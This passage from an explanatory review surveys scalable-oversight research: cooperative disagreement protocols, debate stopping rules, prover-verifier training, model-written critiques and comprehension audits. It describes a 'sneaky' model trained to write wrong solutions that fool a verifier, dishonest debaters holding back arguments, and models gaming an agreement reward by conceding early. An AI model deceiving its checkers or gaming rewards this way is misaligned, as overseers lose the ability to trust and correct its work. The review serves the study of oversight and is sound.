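Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative protocol with AI judges. Two models start with different answers, look for the crux of their disagreement, and decide after each turn whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or reach a turn limit, and a weaker judge then gives a verdict. On difficult exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate, in which neither model could change its answer.

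The improvement comes largely from the two models, because the judge usually accepts an answer they agree on. Jiang and colleagues show that the judge's ability then makes little difference. This is an advantage if the models are honest and well calibrated, as the researchers assume. But if both models adopt the same wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, neither will point out the error to the judge. And if developers rewarded models for reaching agreement, the models could easily earn the reward by giving in early.

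### Rules that limit the role of satisfaction

Other proposals leave an overseer in charge but rely less on whether she feels satisfied. Evidence from human participants supports some of them, while others are still only ideas.

| Rule | What ends the questioning | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Extra round after a first impression or change of mind | A round that leaves the judge's verdict unchanged | Only proposed |
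| Checks fixed in advance | A failed check, a threshold or a limit on rounds | Only proposed |
| Training for checkable answers | The overseer's decision | Tested, with mixed effects |
| Critiques written by a model | The overseer's decision | Tested, with some benefit |
| Comprehension audits | An independent auditor's grade | Only proposed |

The first rule, suggested by the premature endings in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, is that a judge could not end a debate after the opening statements or in the round in which she changed her mind. This would have kept open eight of the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The rule would need a maximum number of rounds, since a judge who changed her mind every round could never stop. A dishonest debater could then save its best argument for the final round, so both sides should write their last statements at the same time, without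 seeing each other's.

Khan and colleagues used a fixed three rounds, which also rules out ending early. Results with AI judges are mixed on whether an extra round helps. It helped a weak judge during training in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But when Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic problems, they saw no measurable change in the judges' performance. With a single AI and no opponent, an extra round may bring only more reassurance.

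When checks are fixed in advance, as in the protocol by Zhang and colleagues, the questioner's satisfaction plays no part in deciding when questioning ends. But these checks catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to check for, and would miss others, such as the hidden defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Answers that are easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed the answers instead of the stopping rule. They trained a small verifier model to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Then they trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that fooled it. They repeated this cycle, and the verifier became harder to fool as training went on.

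People with limited time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful model's, but less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. Training for a small verifier can therefore make correct work easier for people to follow, but it also teaches a model to write more deceptive mistakes. An overseer benefits if she can be confident that the developer released the helpful model and that it stayed helpful. She can't confirm this from the solutions alone, because the sneaky model's solutions were also meant to look correct.

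Models can also write critiques of answers. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 in which these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models. But the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist. Suppose a model that writes critiques flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, it will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. An overseer who rejected every flagged answer would discard more than two right answers for each error she caught, so she has to check the critiques as well.

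Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges often failed to do this. Critiques helped in three of the five model pairings they tested, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less for themselves once they had a critique. Most of the benefit came from a single critique by a model that had not written the answer. An ordinary user could apply this by giving a second AI the question and the answer, then testing its objections, which takes much less work than a full debate.

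### Testing whether the overseer understands

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining the people who oversee AI's work. According to the paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The people who approve this work may no longer understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis.

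These people would have to answer without help from AI. Between them, they would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly and the results well, but they would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than anyone else in the field can. If they failed, work on that part and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything.

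The audits would require people to demonstrate their understanding instead of relying on their sense that they understand. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments give some reason to expect this to help, since people discovered how little they understood when they had to write out an explanation. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully. But they report no trial of the audits themselves, and examining even a sample of the work would take experts' time.

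A team could also pass by clearly explaining a mistaken result, especially if an AI had explained it well to them beforehand. An auditor who asks only how something works might not notice the mistake. It would be harder to pass by repeating an explanation if the auditor also asked what result would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether anyone had looked for it.
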